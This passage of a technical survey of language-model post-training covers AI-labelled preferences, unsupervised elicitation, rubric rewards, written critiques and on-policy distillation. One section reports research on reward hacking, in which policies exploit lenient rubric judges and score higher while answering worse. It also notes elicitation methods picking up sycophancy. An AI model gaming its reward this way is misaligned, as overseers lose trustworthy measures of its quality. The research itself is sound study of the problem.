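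With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on test pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Policies trained with DPO on the relabelled data also did well, and the table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred their answers to those of the starting policy.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
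|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Repeating the human labels and leaving out the doubtful pairs was essential. After five rounds, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 87.7% with these two steps and 75.8% without them. Five rounds with no human labels gave 75.7%. A few thousand corrections have little influence on a reward model that also trains on many more uncorrected mistakes.

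Ordinary data may give smaller gains. If a perfect labeller would match about 75% of single human choices on HH-RLHF, an accuracy near 90% means that the labels in this experiment were far more predictable than raw human choices. Where people disagree, a negative gap may only mean that the pair has no clear winner, in which case a human label would not correct an error.

### Correcting a bias without finding each mistake

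A few trusted labels can also be used to measure a judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 55% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 pairs that people have also labelled, the judge prefers the longer answer in 56% and people prefer it in 50%. The judge's bias is about six points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 49%.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss. Let $\ell(z)$ be the loss for a pair with label $z$, $\hat z$ the judge's label and $z$ the trusted one. With $N$ pairs that only the judge has labelled and $n$ that also have trusted labels, the policy minimises

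$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}} \ell(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{trusted}} w_i\big[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\big].$$

The weights $w_i$ adjust for trusted pairs that come from a different source than the judge's pairs. They give more weight to the kinds of answer that are common in the judge's pairs.

The researchers tested this with deliberately biased judges. For summaries, they made a small judge favour longer answers, so that it agreed with the trusted labels on only 63% of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels in place of people. The table shows how often two evaluators preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset, with a margin of error of about one point.

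| Trusted labels among 14,764 pairs | Haiku: mixed labels | Haiku: corrected | GPT-6 Luna: mixed labels | GPT-6 Luna: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 740 (5%) | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 1,480 (10%) | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| 2,950 (20%) | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 4,430 (30%) | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |
| All | 81.6% | | 77.2% | |

With the correction, 1,480 trusted labels did about as well as 4,430 that were simply mixed in with the judge's labels. The gains were smaller when judged by GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training, than when judged by Haiku, whose preferences the policy was learning.

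However, a team with 2,950 trusted labels could also train on those alone. The published comparison doesn't include this option, which might have done well. By the earlier formula, the judge's 11,800 labels would be worth only about 800 trusted ones, even if all its mistakes were random.

In the length example, combining the judge's labels with the 1,000 human labels gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only if the judge and people disagree on less than 25% of pairs. At 20% disagreement, the corrected figure of 49% has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, compared with 3.1 for the human labels alone. At 10% disagreement, the margin is 1.9 points, which would otherwise take about 2,500 human labels.

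### Labels from a model's agreement with itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to fine-tune models without any human labels. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), assumes that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness. It searches for the set of labels that is most coherent as a whole according to the model, then fine-tunes the model on them.

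Each item is a claim that is true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)\;-\;\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}.$$

The first sum measures mutual predictability. Given all the other claims and their labels as examples, the pretrained model assigns a probability to the label of claim $i$. If the labels follow one concept that the model has learned, each is easy to predict from the rest. In the second sum, $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the labels of claims $i$ and $j$ contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha$, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the two sums.

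The consistency rule is needed because labelling every claim "true" is also very predictable. For comparisons, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. For questions of fact, two different answers cannot both be right. The rule for comparisons also stops the model from favouring an answer because of its position, since it must choose the same answer in both orders.

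The penalty for contradictions can be too weak on its own. For example, two pairs of answers, each compared in both orders, give four claims. If sensible labels (one true and one false for each pair) are each predictable with a probability of 0.9, the first term is $50 \times 4\log 0.9$, or about −21. If all four labels are "true" and predictable with a probability of 0.95, the first term is about −10. The two contradictions, each counted twice, lower the score to about −14, which is still better than −21. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

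The number of possible labellings doubles with every claim, so the algorithm cannot try them all. It starts with eight random labels and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a claim, usually one related to a claim that already has a label. It may also return to a labelled claim, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
2. The model gives the claim its most probable label in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts another, the algorithm compares the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score. This can overturn the older label.
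4. If the total score has risen, the algorithm keeps the change. If it has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, the algorithm keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as $10/(1+0.99\log n)$, where $n$ is the step number. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. Early on, the search can therefore pass through a worse set of labels to reach a better one. The experiments took between two and four steps per claim. Starting with eight wrong labels instead of random ones lowered accuracy only moderately.

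The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and tested them on new claims.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
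| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels are the correct answers except on Alpaca, where one person chose each training label and a majority of four people chose each test label. The model's 2.5-point lead over single human votes therefore does not show that it judges helpfulness better than people in general. The blog task tested a skill at which models beat people, who guessed right 60% of the time.

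ICM's mistakes also did less harm than random ones. When the researchers randomly flipped some labels in a correct set until it was as inaccurate as ICM's, models learned less from it. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are easier to learn from because they better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 4 Sonnet. They built 5,000 pairs of answers, each with the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". These texts were too long to fit into one prompt, so the researchers measured predictability by fine-tuning. They split the pairs into groups, trained a model on all groups but one and had it relabel the group left out. Where two labels conflicted, they kept the one in which the model was more confident.

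One reward model learned from these labels, and another from high-quality human labels for the same data. Each was then used to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following. The reward model used for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants on the RewardBench prompts, and their average scores were the same. The assistant trained without human labels was better on safety and on chat, where it also learned about 2.5 times as fast. It was worse on mathematics and code, perhaps because careful human labels are especially good where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

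Of the two reward models, each trained on 5,000 pairs, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on RewardBench on average. Much of its lead came from two hard parts of the test, where it reached 66% while most of the other reward models were close to chance. The less accurate model again trained an equally good policy, but that result relies on scores from a third reward model, with no human ratings to support it.

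ICM labels have the advantage when human labels are scarce. A reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels outperformed one trained on 512 human labels by 6 points with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15 with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic reported that, in an earlier version of the experiment, a Haiku-based reward model trained with ICM also outperformed one trained with human supervision. Human labels seem to become more useful as the model gets better at learning from them.

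The method saves little money in a case like this. Even at ten dollars each, 5,000 human labels cost $50,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The method would be more valuable for tasks that people judge badly, but people would also find it hard to check the labels on those tasks.

### Later tests

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran ICM on moral judgements with four open models. On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday judgements such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, at least 81% of ICM's labels matched the human ones with every model. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels did slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. The two results are not fully comparable, because the human labels were used to fine-tune chat versions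 of the models, while ICM's labels were used on the pretrained versions.

The gains varied by type of moral question. ICM raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 67% to 96% on common-sense cases, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian ones, where the model has to pick the more pleasant of two events. Common-sense judgements are presumably well represented in the training text, while people can easily disagree about which event is more pleasant.

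Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM cut errors on a test of social bias from 12% to 4%. The test checks whether a model affirms the same human rights for 213 groups of people. Since the desired answer is always to affirm the right, a method that tends to give all claims the same label has an advantage, and the result is weak evidence of its moral judgement.

Reinforcement learning can also use agreement among a model's own answers in place of an answer key, and the model can even write the problems. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter model a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model wrote problems and solved each one several times. It was rewarded for solutions that gave the most common answer, and for problems on which its solutions partly disagreed, since these were neither too easy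 nor too hard. Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations.

Some of this gain did not depend on rewarding correct answers, since rewarding the model only for using the required answer format raised its score on linear equations to 55%. A majority vote also rewards any mistake that the model makes most of the time. For programming, the model wrote its own unit tests instead, and a related model improved from 32% to 39% on competition problems.

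### Preferences that people have to state

Wen and colleagues designed one task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun and always counted as the better one. ICM received the pairs and an instruction to pick the better poem, and its labels were no more accurate than random guessing.

A larger model or a longer search would not have helped, because someone who hated poems about the sun would have supplied the same pairs and the same instruction, and no algorithm could have satisfied both people. ICM can still find a coherent set of labels, for instance by ordinary standards of good poetry, but no one could tell from its score that these were the wrong standards. The same is true of any choice on which reasonable people or organisations differ, such as how blunt an assistant should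 be or which legal requests it should refuse.

Stating such a preference may take very little work. Adding "prefer the poem that mentions the sun" to the instruction would probably have made the task easy, though the researchers did not report trying it. In their Ultimatum Game experiment, Kwon and colleagues conveyed a private threshold with one example and a short explanation. If people can recognise what they prefer but can't easily describe it, they can label examples instead, as in Galatolo and Beloucif's method, which uses 500 labels.

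The preferences of a particular group are a harder case, because a model may learn them in pretraining and lose them in later training. Galatolo and Beloucif examined answers from PRISM, sorted by the raters' location and age. In pretrained models, the average activations for preferred and rejected answers were clearly different. In the versions trained to be assistants, the difference was much smaller or absent. A standard chat model may therefore be a poor judge for people whose tastes differ from those of its original raters, even if its pretrained version would have been a good judge.

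People may also have to intervene when the model knows the right concept but another one is more prominent. Methods like ICM are called *unsupervised elicitation* methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added a distracting feature to mathematics problems. When the feature was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Distracting punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and verb tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that these methods mostly pick up whichever feature is most prominent to the model. In preference data, that feature could be politeness, length or agreement with the user rather than quality.

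Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with a constitution. People would write each principle, the algorithm would label which answer follows it better, and people would check that the model had applied the principle as intended. A small check is enough to catch a large failure. On the poems, 100 human labels would have shown about 50% agreement, give or take ten points, enough to reveal that the model's labels did not follow the preference. It would be much harder to detect that the model was relying on some other prominent feature if that feature gave the right label most of the time. People would then need to label pairs chosen so that the feature and the stated principle favour different answers.

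## Rubrics, written critiques and token-level feedback

A preference label records which of two answers is better, but not why. A judge could also identify which requirements an answer misses, what caused an error or where the error begins. Such feedback can reduce the number of answers the policy must generate during training, but it requires a rubric writer, a capable critic or a teacher model whose probabilities the team can access.

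### How much one judgement conveys

A choice between two answers conveys a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If one answer had a probability $p$ of winning, the average information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0.47 bits at $p = 0.9$ and 0.08 bits at $p = 0.99$. A rating from 1 to 10 conveys at most 3.3 bits. Neither identifies the good part of a long answer. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so if a correct calculation leads to a wrong conclusion, the update makes both less likely.

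Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman wrote in 2025, develops this into a general argument. In REINFORCE, the update from one answer is

$$G = A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient of an answer's log-probability depends only on the policy and the answer, so all the information about the judge's preferences comes from the advantage $A$, a single number. If $A$ can take $B$ different values, one answer provides at most $\log_2 B$ bits of this information, however long it is. Supervised training, by contrast, has a target for every token.

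In one of Schulman's experiments, the policy wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per answer, the run provided about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Text typically contains about one bit per token for a language model, so 320 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each would contain about as much information.

The experiments support this indirectly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's parameters and trains a small number of extra ones. With about 3 million extra parameters, Llama 3.1 8B learned as much from reinforcement learning as it did with all 8 billion parameters trainable. On large supervised datasets, small sets of extra parameters reached their capacity and learning slowed.

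One bit per answer is an upper limit, though, and a policy that never earns a reward learns nothing. The argument also applies only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that trained the model to predict what it will observe, for example, could learn more from each attempt.

Counting bits also ignores how useful they are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that training a model on its own successful answers provides a signal for every token, yet works less well than reinforcement learning. It argues that most of that signal concerns wording that doesn't affect success, while the few bits in a reward all concern the task. This argument assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want, which a biased judge's score does not.

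The blog post *bits per sample* expresses learning per unit of computation as the number of samples produced per unit, multiplied by the bits in each sample. Long answers take more computation to generate, so a richer signal is most valuable when answers are long.

### Scoring answers against a checklist

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. The rubric writers could see a reference answer. They marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these a weight $w_j$ of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is

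$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

One question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. Its rubric has two essential criteria (choosing ethanol and explaining the role of polarity), three important ones, one pitfall and one optional criterion, with a total weight of 5.3. A short answer that only meets the essential criteria and avoids the pitfall earns 2.9/5.3, or 0.55. A longer answer that wrongly chooses benzene but meets every other criterion earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums: a policy can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

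Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum, although ten possible ratings carry less information than seven separate verdicts. The rubric may therefore help mainly by specifying what the judge should check. In both versions, the policy receives one number per answer.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one comparison, they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others. In every row of the table, the judge gave a single rating.

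| What the judge saw besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric that a model wrote unaided helped about as much as showing the judge a reference answer. When the model was given a reference answer, its rubric was as good as a physician's, so an expert could save time by supplying answers instead of rubrics. Without reference answers, it made little difference which model wrote the rubrics. Rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, and those from a 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as those from o3-mini. A generic list of criteria for all prompts did worse than prompt-specific rubrics.

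HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also scores answers with rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The best rubric reward raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to plain ratings. The relative gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. That result is more trustworthy because the exam is scored with an answer key.

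Rubrics require one extra call per prompt to write the rubric, which later passes over the same prompts can reuse. They do not reduce the number of judge calls. With 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, one pass takes 320,000 calls if the judge checks the whole rubric at once, and about 2.4 million if it checks each criterion separately. Rubrics can reduce the need for human labels, or for a larger judge, because they improved the accuracy of small judges most.

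Another approach is to derive one general rubric from preference pairs. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model propose criteria to explain each human preference and revise them until a judge using them picked the preferred answer. An algorithm then selected a varied subset of the criteria, which stopped changing after 70 pairs. With the resulting rubric, Qwen3 8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, while a Skywork reward model built on the same base and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. But Qwen3 8B already scored 74.4% without the rubric, so the comparison overstates what the 70 pairs contributed. The best Skywork model of that size, mentioned earlier, also scored higher than Qwen3 8B with the rubric. None of these figures comes from a trained policy.

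For tasks with an answer key, the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a complement to the answer check, since they can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. *AutoRubric* (2025) reports an average of 53.4% on five tests of reasoning about images after training with rubric rewards on a tenth of the data, compared with 53.0% after training on all the data with answer checks alone. This is weak evidence of a tenfold saving, because with answer checks alone, adding the other nine tenths of the data had barely raised the average. With rubrics, training on the full dataset raised it to 55.3%.

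### How policies exploit rubrics

The non-reasoning judges that Liu, Yu and colleagues used, described earlier, failed to prevent over-optimisation even with rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies, not used in training, served as a reference panel.

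Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria for which the whole panel rejected the credit. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved until the end.

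A better judge did not solve the second problem, which was in the rubrics. The panel's three models preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they could not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, conciseness by 2.9 and overall quality by 1.0.

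The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on claims being correct or on leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing every way it could be wrong or long-winded. No human raters compared the models in this study, so it is unclear which of the panel's two verdicts people would share. Still, it is a bad sign for open-ended answers if the reward improves only when the rubric is in view.

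Some newer methods change the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria by comparing pairs of answers as the policy develops. It reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone, but the method requires extra model calls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead randomly leaves out some criteria when computing the reward. It also found that quality under rubric rewards rises and then falls on prompts unlike those in training, as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models.

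Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that can be computed without a judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weaker judge's score kept rising until near the end of the run, so it would have given no reason to stop earlier.

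### Critiques that improve the prompt

A written critique can name the mistake and suggest a correction, which no score can do. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, used critiques to rewrite a model's instructions while leaving its parameters unchanged. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It runs the model with the current prompt on a few training problems.
2. A scoring program returns a score for each attempt and a text, such as an error message or a list of failed criteria.
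3. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts and the feedback, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same problems, the algorithm tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool.

The algorithm chooses the next prompt to revise from those that achieved the best score on at least one validation problem. A prompt that is mediocre overall can therefore remain a candidate if it solves a problem that others don't. With this rule, the average score on four tasks improved by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the algorithm always revised the prompt with the highest average.

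The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 sampled answers per task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Answers sampled by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Protecting private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
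| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, while GRPO gained 3.7 using about six times as many answers. Most of GEPA's answers served only to test new prompts. Between 79 and 737 answers per task produced feedback for revisions.

Nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from the two document-search tasks, where the model had to learn a procedure that is easy to write as instructions, such as searching next for a person or place mentioned in the first document. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, but its six-point lead on AIME amounts to about two of the 30 problems. The budget of 24,000 answers also favours GEPA. Agrawal and colleagues note that GRPO projects often use up to hundreds of thousands, and on HotpotQA GRPO had barely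 started to improve. The results show that critiques are more efficient on a small budget, but they don't show whether GRPO would still be behind on a large one.

The method needs fewer sampled answers but adds calls to the model that rewrites the prompt, and a longer prompt adds some compute to every later request. It requires feedback that explains failures and a model that can learn from it. It works with closed models because it needs no access to parameters. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

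### Critiques that train the policy

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used written feedback to change the parameters. Their method, SDPO, relies on the fact that a model can often recognise its mistake once it has read a comment on it. The policy answers a prompt $x$ and receives feedback $f$. The same model then reads the prompt and the feedback and recalculates the probability of every token in the original answer, without writing a new one. For a possible next token $v$ at position $t$, the advantage is

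$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The policy writes code that includes $n$ because of a "+ 1", and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the policy gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.1 afterwards. The advantage of that token is then −2.2. The function's name is as likely as before, so its advantage is about zero. GRPO would have given both the same negative advantage.

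The researchers tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3 8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many sampled answers. Training used half of each problem's tests and the final evaluation used all of them, so these gains seem to be on the training problems rather than new ones. On science questions and tool use, where the test questions were separate from the training questions, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%.

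In programming, SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged its advantages into one number per answer, so the feedback helped even without token-level detail. Using a separate advantage for each token improved results further. A second experiment varied what the model read before re-evaluating its answer.

| Additional information | Accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages | 39.9% |
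| A correct solution by the policy to the same problem, if there was one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the policy's original answer | 44.5% |

Using error messages alone worked no better than GRPO, so much of the benefit came from combining them with one of the policy's own successful attempts. Repeating the original answer made the model too likely to stick to it.

Written feedback can also help when every attempt fails and a pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. On problems where 64 attempts together had less than a 3% chance of success, SDPO learned from the error messages of each failed attempt and found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

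SDPO needs no extra sampled answers and no stronger model. It adds one more forward pass over each answer, which takes much less time than generating it. But the policy has to be good at using feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and with Qwen2.5 1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Training also became unstable unless the version of the model that received the feedback changed more slowly than the policy.

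The feedback in these experiments came from programs, so the results do not show how well a judge's critiques would work. *MulFeRL* (2026) describes a version of SDPO in which GPT-4o writes up to 1,024 tokens of feedback per answer. A critique of that length takes far more compute to generate than a score, and a wrong one could mislead the policy at every token. Evidence on open-ended writing is also limited. Qwen3 8B scored 13.7 on Arena Hard's creative writing prompts before training on code, 11.1 after SDPO and 10.8 after GRPO. Because neither run trained on writing, these drops measure forgetting, not how well critiques teach style.

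### A teacher's probability for every token

If a stronger model is available, it can grade the policy's answers token by token without writing a critique. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, written by Kevin Lu in 2025, describes the method. The policy writes an answer, the teacher reads it, and each token receives the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

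If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.18. On average, these updates reduce the KL divergence of the policy from the teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers also provides a target for every token, but only in contexts that occur in those answers. Here the policy is trained on its own answers, so it learns how the teacher would continue after the policy's mistakes.

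One example is a trick question about how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The policy treated it as arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began the arithmetic, but not the final number, which was predictable from what came before. A single score would have penalised every part of the answer equally.

Lu measured the saving by training Qwen3 8B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then using the result as a teacher for the original model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps, while distillation reached the same level in fewer than 10. Because distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation. But the teacher existed only because reinforcement learning had already found a good strategy, so the saving applies to copying a skill, not discovering it.

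When a teacher model already exists, distilling from it can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. The Qwen team, whose result Lu set out to replicate, used 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6%. Distillation from a teacher raised it to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours. In Lu's run, the score rose from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps, with 77,000 prompts and four answers to each. Distillation can also work with far fewer prompts. Lu's policy came close to the teacher's AIME score after training on 5,120 answers to a single mathematics problem.

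The method can also restore behaviour that other training has damaged. Lu fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3 8B raised it to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. IFEval automatically checks requirements such as format, so this result too is little evidence of the quality of free writing.

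On-policy distillation replaces judge calls with one pass of the teacher model over each answer. The teacher does not have to generate text, and it can grade unfinished answers. But the method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the policy wrote, which in practice usually means using a teacher with open weights. The teacher must also be able to produce good answers, not just recognise them as a judge does. Even a teacher that scores higher than the policy may not help. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the two models must have compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities that the policy's earlier training did not cover.

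Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the policy is doing what the teacher would probably do. That rules out the usual kind of over-optimisation, but the policy also learns the teacher's faults. To teach a preference that the teacher does not already follow, a team could put the preference or a rubric in the teacher's prompt and distil the resulting behaviour into a policy whose prompt omits it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured almost exactly this difference, between the same policy with and without the rubric, but used it only as a warning sign to decide when to stop training.

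## Prompting, demonstrations and reinforcement learning compared

A team can teach a model a behaviour without a judge by putting a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, or by using SFT on good example answers (demonstrations). Reinforcement learning needs only judgements on answers that the policy writes itself. The most efficient method depends mostly on whether the model already has the ability, and on whether good answers are easier to write or to recognise.

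### Eliciting an ability and creating one

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider it too coarse to describe SFT as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery, as researchers often do. In their terms, training elicits an ability if it makes the model do reliably what it could already do within a realistic number of attempts, and creates an ability if it lets the model produce something it could not produce before. Both SFT and reinforcement learning can do either. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can teach a policy to write answers it would never have found, while reinforcement learning may only make a rare answer common.

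The KL-penalised objective from the first section shows how a rare answer becomes common. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so answer $a$ becomes more likely than answer $b$ when

$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) \;>\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}.$$

If a good answer starts out a thousand times less likely than a bad one, it needs a reward advantage of 6.9β to become equally likely, or 0.35 when β is 0.05. An answer that starts out a billion times less likely needs an advantage of only 1.04. In theory, a modest reward advantage can therefore make almost any good answer the usual one, but the policy has to produce the answer before it can be rewarded. In a run with 512,000 sampled answers, an answer with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.05% chance of appearing.

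Li and Liu sort cases by how hard the behaviour is to reach. If the model already shows it in ordinary use, as with many formats and styles, demonstrations and preference labels both just make it more consistent. If it appears only once in many attempts, a reward can pick out the rare successes, whereas ordinary demonstrations may contain none. If it takes a long chain of unlikely steps, training has to include search, tools or rewards for partial progress. If nothing in the process produces the behaviour, the model needs new information.

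A team can check whether reinforcement learning would elicit a behaviour or create it by sampling many answers from the starting model and looking for the behaviour. The result depends on the number of samples. Li and Liu offer arguments rather than experiments, but their advice on comparisons is still useful. When reinforcement learning beats SFT, the reward may have selected better answers than the demonstrations contained, so a fair test would also apply SFT to the selected answers.

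### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

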